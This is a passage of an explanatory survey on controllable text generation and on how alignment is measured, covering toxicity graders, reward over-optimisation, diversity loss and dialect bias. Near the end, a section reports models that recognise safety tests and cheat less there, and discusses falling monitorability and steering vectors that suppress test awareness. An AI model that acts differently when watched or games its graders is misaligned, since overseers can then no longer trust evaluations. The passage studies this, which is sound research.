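The last column shows the number of different word pairs divided by the length of the text, and it hardly changed. By this measure, DExperts lost fluency but not diversity.

One of Liu and colleagues' prompts begins "Trust in automation can only evolve from". With α = −2, the continuation is a warning about dependence on automation, and with α = −3.2, it describes automation as incoherent, artificial and worthless. They point out that a marketing pitch and a friendly chatbot need different amounts of positivity, so a developer or user could choose α to suit the purpose.

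The best point on such a curve depends on how much fluency one is willing to lose for a given amount of sentiment. The same α also has different effects on different prompts. For prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25, α = 3.2 produced positive text only 36.4% of the time.

### Applying control only where it fits

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, blamed the trade-off on applying control at the wrong positions. They had PPLM write about the military, starting from "The potato". After the words "one of the world's first", GPT-2's likely next words were ones like "crops" or "vegetables". Strong control forced in "war" instead, and the text soon broke down into "it was war war for war".

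The CAT-PAW method multiplies the control strength at each token by a factor based on the base model's next-word predictions. In the simpler version, this factor is the total probability that the base model gives to a list of attribute words, divided by a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, a total of 0.01 cuts the control to a fifth of its strength, and 0.15 triples it. In the potato text, CAT-PAW allowed "major crops" and then introduced the British navy in the next sentence, when "army" and "navy" were already among GPT-2's likely next words.

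This is consistent with how KL divergence works, since raising the probability of an already likely token increases the divergence less than raising that of an unlikely one. It also addresses See and colleagues' observation that no single weight suits every input.

To measure the trade-off, Gu and colleagues varied the control strength and fitted a straight line to perplexity against the probability of positive sentiment. The table shows how much perplexity rose for each increase of 10 percentage points in that probability.

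| Method | Original | With CAT-PAW |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 13.7 | 5.7 |
| GeDi | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| FUDGE | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| DExperts | 6.5 | 3.0 |

Human raters saw less of a difference. At each method's best setting, CAT-PAW raised PPLM's fluency from 2.73 to 3.03 out of 5, but raised DExperts' only from 3.46 to 3.48. The sentiment test used just two prompts, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". Both are hard cases. For example, PPLM without CAT-PAW produced "My dog died when I gave him a wonderful surprise gift!"

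CAT-PAW needs an attribute that shows up in individual words. Gu and colleagues say it can't handle a style such as clickbait, and even the military word list caused trouble because "tank" and "company" have other meanings.

### When perplexity hides the damage

These curves use perplexity as a stand-in for fluency, and the sentiment experiment of Dathathri and colleagues shows how badly that can go wrong.

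| System | Correct sentiment, according to people | Perplexity | Fluency, according to people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.3% | 42.1 | 3.54 |
| Best of several GPT-2 texts | 41.5% | 44.6 | 3.65 |
| Hidden-state updates | 39.6% | 41.8 | 2.79 |
| Updates and best of several | 73.7% | 46.6 | 3.29 |
| Weighted decoding* | 18.9% | 31.7 | 3.67 |

\* Rated in a separate comparison, in which full PPLM scored 3.75 for fluency.

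Changing the hidden states with PPLM left perplexity the same but cut the fluency rating by 0.75. With about 90 texts per system, that drop is too large to be chance. Repetition is a likely cause, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so its perplexity is low. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.75 to 0.70, and fluency partly recovered when PPLM discarded repetitive drafts and chose among the rest.

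Weighted decoding had the lowest perplexity but gave no more control than plain GPT-2, so ranking these systems by perplexity alone would have put an ineffective method first.

Average perplexity can also exaggerate a loss of fluency. In Liu and colleagues' test, PPLM's positive text had an average perplexity of 142, which they attributed to a few degenerate texts with extremely high scores.

### The alignment tax

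Preference fine-tuning rarely produces gibberish, but it can make a model worse at other tasks, which Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. After RLHF, their models did worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), choosing plausible endings for short passages (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues worried that an alignment tax would give people a reason to use more capable but less aligned models.

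Strengthening the KL penalty sharply reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Measuring the divergence from GPT-3, instead of from the model at the start of RLHF, gave similar results. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on the training prompts. Only 2.6% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers were questions about a supplied text, the category closest to SQuAD and DROP.

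Ouyang and colleagues got better results by also training the model during RLHF to predict text from GPT-3's original training data. This reduced the drops in performance on every dataset without making labellers like the responses less. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the reading tests and translation.

Users of PPLM and DExperts can escape any such tax by switching the control off.

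### Over-optimising a reward model

Too much optimisation can make a model worse even at the task it was trained for. To measure this cheaply, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as ground truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the ground-truth score.

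With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. The first term is the square-root growth from the bell-curve example, and the second is the reward lost to the proxy's errors. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the true reward peaks at a divergence of 4, or about 148 drafts, and returns to zero at a divergence of 16.

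Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Larger proxies trained on more comparisons were less prone to over-optimization. Making the language model larger hardly changed the divergence at which the true reward peaked.

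Random error in the proxy explains only part of the pattern. If half of the variation in its scores were normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy reward would add only half a point of true reward, but true reward would still keep rising. It actually fell, so the proxy must have made systematic mistakes that optimisation could find.

The 2025 paper on inference-time reward hacking gives a theory of the same decline in best-of-n and related methods. The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements are used as the true reward. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the decline.

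How much divergence is safe depends on the preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume normally distributed rewards and prove that the gain from a divergence budget *K* and *M* comparisons is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to the current prompt. When *K* is the smaller term, this is the bell-curve formula again. The other term is the limit set by the data, because a system can't reliably pick out the best responses if nobody has compared them. With *p* = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the useful budget, from 7.6 to 14.5, but raises the maximum gain by only 38%.

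Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Gao and colleagues also used a model as the true reward, so neither set of experiments can show where human judgement would differ.

The idea of a distance budget and the practice of plotting whole curves both carried over from PPLM to alignment. But the budget is not a sound basis for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverges far more from the original model than best-of-n does for the same improvement, and some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the reward.

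### Turning up a steering vector

Hidden-state methods have a distance budget too. Kanai and colleagues, who search for good responses by adding random noise to the last hidden states, penalise the KL divergence between shifted and unshifted noise. If *u*ₜ is the shift at token *t* and σ is now the standard deviation of the noise, this divergence is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_t \lVert u_t\rVert^2$$

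Doubling the shift quadruples the penalty, which is an upper bound on the divergence between the resulting texts. This bound supports Kanai and colleagues' expectation that the penalty limits reward hacking.

For an ordinary steering vector without noise, the divergence also grows with roughly the square of the strength while the strength is small. No such simple rule holds at larger strengths, so developers have to measure what the model loses. When Chen and Arditi subtracted a hallucination vector, for example, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on newly taught facts. PPLM's low fluency ratings were an early sign of the same problem, but they measured only how the text read. Text can read well and still contain worse reasoning, so the steering tests from late 2026 also measure capability.

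### Less varied answers

Preference fine-tuning can reduce diversity even when the reward model is accurate. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the base model writes each answer half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β = 1, the tilted distribution assigns A a probability of 60%, but with β = 0.1 it assigns A 98%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO over-represent majority preferences in this way.

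In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF made a model's summaries more alike, whether they were of the same text or of different texts.

But RLHF is not always the main cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

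| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of diversity came from training the models to imitate examples, before any preference training. The Think model learned from the reasoning of only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this made its answers uniform. The final reinforcement-learning stage of Think and Instruct had no KL penalty, yet it changed average diversity very little. Limiting how far a model moves from its starting point seems to matter less for diversity here than the variety of the training examples.

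Decoding-time papers such as PPLM and DExperts routinely reported diversity alongside control and fluency. Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation of InstructGPT covered preferences, truthfulness, toxicity, bias and benchmarks, but not diversity. Repeating the old diversity measurements would not have been enough, because they count different words and phrases. When the Think model wrote stories, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The old measurements could have shown this change as an improvement.

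Some of the lost diversity had no value because it came from wrong answers. Removing them accounted for 62% of the loss on one set of programming problems, but only about 17% on a test of following precise instructions. Variety among attempts is still useful because it can help a model solve more problems when it has several tries. A model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest scores 50% with either one attempt or 16. A model with a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt scores only 30% with one attempt, but over 99% with 16. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that success over many attempts can fall during reinforcement learning, and proposes a reward to prevent this.

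The trade-off between control and quality has shrunk a lot since GPT-2. A language-model judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On school mathematics, Think got 93% right on a single attempt, against 56% for the base model. The trade-off between control and diversity remains, since the preferred stories were 63% less varied. RL-Zero kept its diversity largely because it changed less from the base model. The judge preferred its stories only about half the time, and its accuracy in mathematics was between 49% and 61%. These are small open models, and the balance may be different in the most capable ones.

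Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at generation time alone can't restore the lost diversity, but they tested only one such change, which was to stop the Think model from reasoning before it answered. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) has the base model and the aligned model generate text together, which restores a source of variety that the aligned model has lost. Further training can also help. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), it can make a model more or less varied, whichever the target data require.

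### Who sets the strength

PPLM and DExperts let the user set the strength of control for each text, whereas preference fine-tuning gives everyone the same model. Decoding-time realignment makes the strength adjustable again, but only for people who can run both the original and the fine-tuned model. Most users can't, so they can adjust only the prompt.

Strong training can weaken that form of control too. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned three models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. At first the models could easily answer from either side when told to. With more training, or a weaker KL penalty, they increasingly answered from the trained side whatever the instruction said. This also happened on topics left out of the training.

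In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Training them on that task alone restored much of their ability to follow the instruction and left their default answers mostly unchanged. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, so models trained on many goals at once may lose less.

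## How control and alignment are measured

Choosing a control strength requires measuring its effect. For topic and sentiment, researchers could pay a few people to read the generated texts. Toxicity is harder to measure this way because a model may produce toxic text only once in dozens of attempts, and reading that many samples is slow and unpleasant. Researchers therefore mostly used an automatic grader to measure toxicity, much as alignment researchers now use reward models and language models.

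### RealToxicityPrompts

The standard toxicity test is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). It takes 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit and uses the first half of each as a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores each continuation from 0 to 1. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion.

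The test has two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Liu and colleagues also reported it for DExperts. Toxicity probability, which the table gives, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Gehman and colleagues used both measures to compare ways of detoxifying the smallest GPT-2.

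| System | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% |
| Conditional training with a "non-toxic" label | 84% | 44% |
| Banned words | 81% | 43% |
| Weighted decoding with learned scores for each token | 80% | 39% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% |

PPLM's lead is partly due to its smaller number of continuations per prompt, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 per prompt for PPLM instead of 25, because each took 14 seconds, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's 48% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 draws would imply a risk of 2.6% per draw, and only 23% over 10 draws. Since real prompts differ in risk, the comparable figure for GPT-2 is somewhere between 23% and 48%. This may be one reason why Liu and colleagues later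 found that PPLM made almost no difference.

No method was reliable. For 327 of the prompts, every system tested wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9.

Gehman and colleagues also compared Perspective API's ratings with their own. They agreed with the API on 88% of 100 web documents but on only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The API was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, so text by a language model differed from its training data.

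### One classifier as guide and grader

An early version of Perspective API rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Suppose a classifier with the same flaw grades 1,000 texts written by a model, of which 40 are insulting and 20 harmlessly mention that someone is gay, and flags all 60. A control method guided by that classifier then removes 10 of the insults and all 20 harmless mentions. Measured toxicity halves, from 60 texts to 30, but the number of insults falls by only a quarter. The rest of the measured drop comes from removing harmless mentions of gay people.

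A second classifier would expose this only if it made different mistakes, and classifiers trained on similar data tend to make similar ones. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives DExperts as an example of such circular grading and says that its training labels came from Perspective API's scores. That is slightly wrong, since human annotators had labelled the comments. But the comments came from a public competition run by Jigsaw, which also made Perspective API, the classifier that graded the results. DExperts and Perspective API therefore probably shared many blind spots.

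Among 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 that evaluated language models with it and 29 that filtered training data with it. Companies also used it for both purposes, and in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering manager Lucy Vasserman named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as users.

### Scores close to zero

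Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested how far these scores can be trusted. They worked at DeepMind, and one of them was Sumanth Dathathri, the first author of the PPLM paper. Their base model had 1.4 billion parameters and had learned from C4, a large collection of web text. They reduced its toxicity in three ways:

- They removed documents with a high Perspective API score from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents.
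- They filtered the output by drawing up to four continuations and returning the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, they returned the one with the lowest score.
- They applied PPLM.

Perspective API was deliberately used for the training data because it matched the final grader most closely, but it was not used for the output filter, where it would have been scoring outputs it had helped select. The table again gives the toxicity probability.

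| System | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 16% | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 5% | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest data filter | 4% | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 1% | 31% | 5% |
| Data and output filters | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| All three | 0% | 8% | 1% |

Welbl and colleagues then collected human ratings of 300 continuations for each setting they studied. At least three of their 49 annotators rated each continuation. Highly toxic scores had become rare, so the team deliberately included more high-scoring texts and corrected for this when averaging.

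On average, human toxicity ratings and automatic scores fell together, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But among continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores predicted, and this gap widened as the intervention got stronger. After strong intervention, most of the texts that the API flagged were false positives.

Some of the evidence for this is thin. With all three methods combined, only three continuations were left in the top band of scores. Agreement between people and the API also didn't fall steadily. The rank correlation was 0.49 for the unmodified model, 0.17 with both filters, and 0.49 again when PPLM was added to the filters.

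Human annotators were also an imperfect standard. They disagreed about sarcasm, quoted insults and rudeness towards Nazis. Their agreement with one another was about 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a survey, 62% of them said that rating toxic text affected their well-being more than similar tasks without it, which is a good reason to want an automatic grader.

### Why high scores became false alarms

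Gehman and colleagues read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw had normalised the scores on a set of texts of which half were toxic. The 90% therefore holds only for a set like that. If *s* is the score and π is the true share of toxic texts, Bayes' rule gives the chance *P* that a text with this score is toxic:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

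| Share of toxic texts | Chance that a text scored 0.9 is toxic |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |

This assumes that toxic and harmless texts look like the ones in Jigsaw's set, which is only roughly true of a language model's output. Still, it explains much of what Welbl and colleagues saw. As a model produces fewer toxic texts, a larger share of the remaining high scores must be mistakes, even if the classifier is as accurate as before. The disagreement therefore doesn't prove that the models had learned to exploit the classifier.

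The mistakes had a pattern, though. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the flagged texts from the unmodified model and 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest data filter. One of the researchers read 50 of these texts and judged about a third harmless, a third unclear and a third toxic. Other mistakes came from cutting texts off after 20 tokens, which can leave the "ass" of a longer word at the end and set off the classifier.

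Once most flagged texts are false alarms, lowering the toxicity score further mainly means suppressing harmless text. Welbl and colleagues doubted that more progress on these measures would make models seem less toxic to people.

### What the filtered models wrote less well

Filtering the training data also made the models worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did about as well as an unfiltered one with 417 million parameters. The larger model's accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

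Welbl and colleagues measured the damage for each group using the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The unmodified model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, it rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which had started with the lowest loss. The loss also rose more for text in African-American English than for text in white-aligned English.

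The human ratings of text quality didn't reveal any of this, because a model can write good sentences while avoiding certain subjects. The share of continuations that people found comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt changed by at most four percentage points.

Loss can miss the problem as well, as a short proof in the same paper makes clear. Suppose an output filter accepts a text *x* with probability *c*(*x*), which is never less than ε. The accepted texts then follow the distribution *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*)/*Z*, where *Z* is the overall acceptance rate. Since *Z* is at most 1, the new probability *q*(*x*) is at least ε*p*(*x*). For a text of *n* tokens this means

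$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln q(x) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{n}\ln p(x) + \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If a badly biased filter rejects 99 out of 100 texts about actresses, ε is 0.01. For texts of 100 tokens, the loss can then rise by at most 0.046, which raises perplexity by less than 5%. Texts about actresses could become almost a hundred times rarer without a noticeable change in perplexity.

Over-suppression is still an open problem. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists the loss of legitimate dialect and identity-related text among the field's persistent difficulties.

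### A grader that changed without notice

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective API in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Of the roughly 25,000 full sentences that had scored 0.75 or more in 2020, 5,228 still did.

The texts were the same, but Jigsaw had retrained the classifier, with good reason, since slurs change and the old version had known biases. But Jigsaw did not number the versions, and it warned users that scores could change without an announcement.

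Researchers often copy older systems' scores from earlier papers, so a new method graded by a more lenient version of the scoring tool looks better than it should. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022 whose developers had copied baseline scores from the DExperts paper. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months, but it looked more toxic relative to the other baselines than it had in the published comparison.

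HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time, had the same problem. It had been running for about six months and covered 37 models. Rescoring their stored texts changed the share of toxic output for 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, even though its texts were the same. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of control texts and rescoring it whenever a model joins. If those scores change, every older result needs rescoring.

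Perspective API will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw won't help users migrate. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can compare later classifiers with it. For new work, they recommend human labels or open-weight classifiers with a fixed version. OpenAI's moderation service is an obvious substitute, but relying on it would recreate the same problem, because its "latest" version can also change without users knowing.

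The style of test will outlive its grader. Dan and colleagues list successors to RealToxicityPrompts with prompts in 17 and 28 languages.

### Reward models and language models as judges

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT with RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark taken directly from the older research. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but more when the prompt asked for toxic language.

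Alignment researchers wanted to measure much more than toxicity. For general quality, they used reward models and language models that compare two responses. The same model can be used both to steer text and to score it. In ARGS, for instance, the reward model that steered the text also measured the improvement in reward. Training with one reward model and scoring with another is safer, but if both were trained on the same comparisons, the second can share the first one's mistakes, as Perspective API could share those of DExperts.

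Zheng and colleagues measured several biases of language-model judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another, but when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, its verdict stayed the same in only about 65% of cases. They also padded answers that contained a list by adding a reworded copy of it. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model rated the padded answer higher in about 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in about 9%.

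A preference for long answers is especially harmful in training, because writing more is so easy to learn. Dubois and colleagues proposed a correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). AlpacaEval reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline. They fitted a statistical model to the judge's decisions, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{judge prefers the model}) = \sigma(\text{quality} + \text{length effect})$$

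where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. They then set the length effect to zero and calculated the win rate again. If quality contributes 0.2 and length 0.6, for example, the raw win rate is 69% and the corrected one 55%.

Telling one GPT-4 model to give detailed answers instead of brief ones raised its raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, but raised its length-corrected win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The length-corrected ranking also agreed better than the raw ranking with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models.

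The correction uses only an answer's length, so it can't distinguish answers that are longer because they contain something useful from those that are padded. It also corrects only one bias. As an earlier section described, removing the effect of length did not stop over-optimisation in DPO, so the models must have been exploiting other errors too.

All of these problems had appeared earlier with toxicity classifiers, but there is little sign that alignment researchers learned about them from that work. Anyone who optimises against an automatic grader for long enough will probably run into them.

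### Scoring control and quality together

A model that answered every prompt with "I see." would get an almost perfect score on RealToxicityPrompts. To guard against high scores for useless responses, control researchers reported fluency in a separate column, and See and colleagues asked people about several qualities of the same conversation. With separate scores, readers must decide for themselves how much fluency to give up for a gain in control.

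AxBench rates each response on whether it expresses the target concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. It combines the three ratings using their harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of their inverses, and the overall score is zero if any rating is zero. For example, if the task is to give cooking advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, a response with fluent, helpful advice but no reference to the bridge scores zero.

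| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice, no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Awkward advice that mentions the bridge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.20 |

The first and third answers have the same ordinary mean, although steering achieved nothing in the first. The harmonic mean improves on the separate columns used in 2019 because neither weak steering nor wrecked text can score well. But a score of zero doesn't show which of the three ratings was zero. A language model gives all three ratings, so its biases affect every part of the score.

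### Models that recognise a test

All these measures assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. This was a safe assumption for GPT-2, which continued whatever text it was given. The papers on detoxifying it discussed biased graders but did not discuss whether a model might notice it was being graded.

Evaluators can no longer safely assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of real tasks but on only 2% of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the measured cheating rate will be about 5%.

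The firm Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being evaluated, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). If safety tests become less reliable, developers depend more on monitoring models in use. Such monitoring is also becoming harder, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), states that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

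A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the test's validity only if the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. A model that suspected a test just as often during real work might behave the same way in both settings.

One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is in a benchmark can change how it behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models on a wider set of such tasks, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls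 it very tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning.

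Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose improved the results substantially, and naming a wrong one worsened them. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line specified that the test was about behaviour.

A test can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is, and correcting for the error requires knowing its direction. One way to find the direction is to compare test results with the model's behavior in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits by adversarial testers.

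### Steering a model to ignore the test

Activation steering, a method of control, can also be used for measurement. Researchers compute a difference-of-means vector from prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real use, then subtract it from the model's activations during a safety test. If the model then behaves worse, its good results may have depended on recognising the test.

Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described the results in the model's system card, the safety report published with its 2025 release. Suppressing the model's internal signs of recognition made it misbehave more often in some tests.

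It is hard to check whether such a steered model behaves as it would in real use, because nobody knows how it would behave there. Hua and colleagues created a case where this was known in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They trained a model to add type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a program handles, to its Python code only during tests. They then made a steering vector from the model as it was before this training. With the vector, the model wrote code as it did outside tests, even when the prompt contained a clear sign that it was being tested.

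That is encouraging, but type hints are a harmless habit that the researchers had put into the model. In a safety test, the direction for "this is a test" may overlap with the one for "something here is suspicious". Subtracting the test direction could make the model less careful in general, so it would misbehave more whether or not recognizing the test had been restraining it. A comparison with random vectors, like the one in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, can't separate two concepts that share a direction.

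## What happens on unfamiliar inputs and dialects

An average toxicity score can hide the fact that a method works well for most people but badly for some. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) checked for this across dialects in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways and tested the results on harmless tweets in African-American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation. They compared these with results on the same tweets rewritten in what they call White-aligned English (mainstream English below).

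Two of the four methods were PPLM and GeDi. The third trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic comments, and the fourth generated ten continuations and returned the one a classifier rated least toxic. All four used the same public collection of online comments to define toxicity.

### Perplexity by dialect

In the first test, Xu and colleagues measured how well each detoxified model predicted existing tweets, without having it generate any text. Ideally, detoxification would lower the probability the model assigns to toxic tweets without changing the probability it assigns to harmless ones.

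Perplexity rose substantially on toxic tweets, but it also rose unevenly on harmless ones. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for harmless tweets in mainstream English and by 4.3 for harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". A few words can cause a rise of this size. In a 20-token tweet, making one token a million times less likely doubles the perplexity.

GeDi was also tested at different control strengths. Unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on mainstream English. With strong detoxification, the ratio reached almost 400, meaning that a typical token in the original African-American English tweets had about 1/400 of the probability of a typical token in the mainstream English rewrites.

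The ratio can grow this fast because GeDi raises its class probability to a power. Suppose a dialect word appears four times as often in comments labelled toxic as in the others. If the classes are equally likely, the word gets a 0.2 probability of being harmless, compared with 0.5 for a neutral word. A power of 0.3 makes the dialect word about a quarter less likely relative to the neutral one, while GeDi's default of 30 makes it nearly a trillion times less likely. Xu and colleagues used 0.3 in their main comparison because the default gave nearly infinite perplexities.

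These numbers make GeDi's writing look worse than it is, because in normal use GeDi generates its own text and never has to predict a tweet it would be unlikely to produce. They are better evidence of how much GeDi lowers the probability of text in the dialect.

### What the raters saw

Xu and colleagues also had the models continue the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect. Crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from plain GPT-2. They found the text from all four methods less toxic, but also less fluent for every method except further training. Over 80% of the crowdworkers found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt.

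Quality was lower still for prompts in African-American English. Raters preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often as for mainstream prompts. GeDi continued one tweet about a man disrespecting a woman with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The sample was small, with fifty prompts per dialect shared among four methods, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

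### Biased labels and unfamiliar text

Xu and colleagues blame two biases in the toxicity labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for rudeness. Much online abuse also targets minorities, so the names of minority groups appear unusually often in genuinely toxic comments. A classifier can reduce its training error by treating both the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity, and a control method that follows the classifier will then avoid them. Fine-tuning on the comments labelled non-toxic has a similar effect, because these contain less of the dialect.

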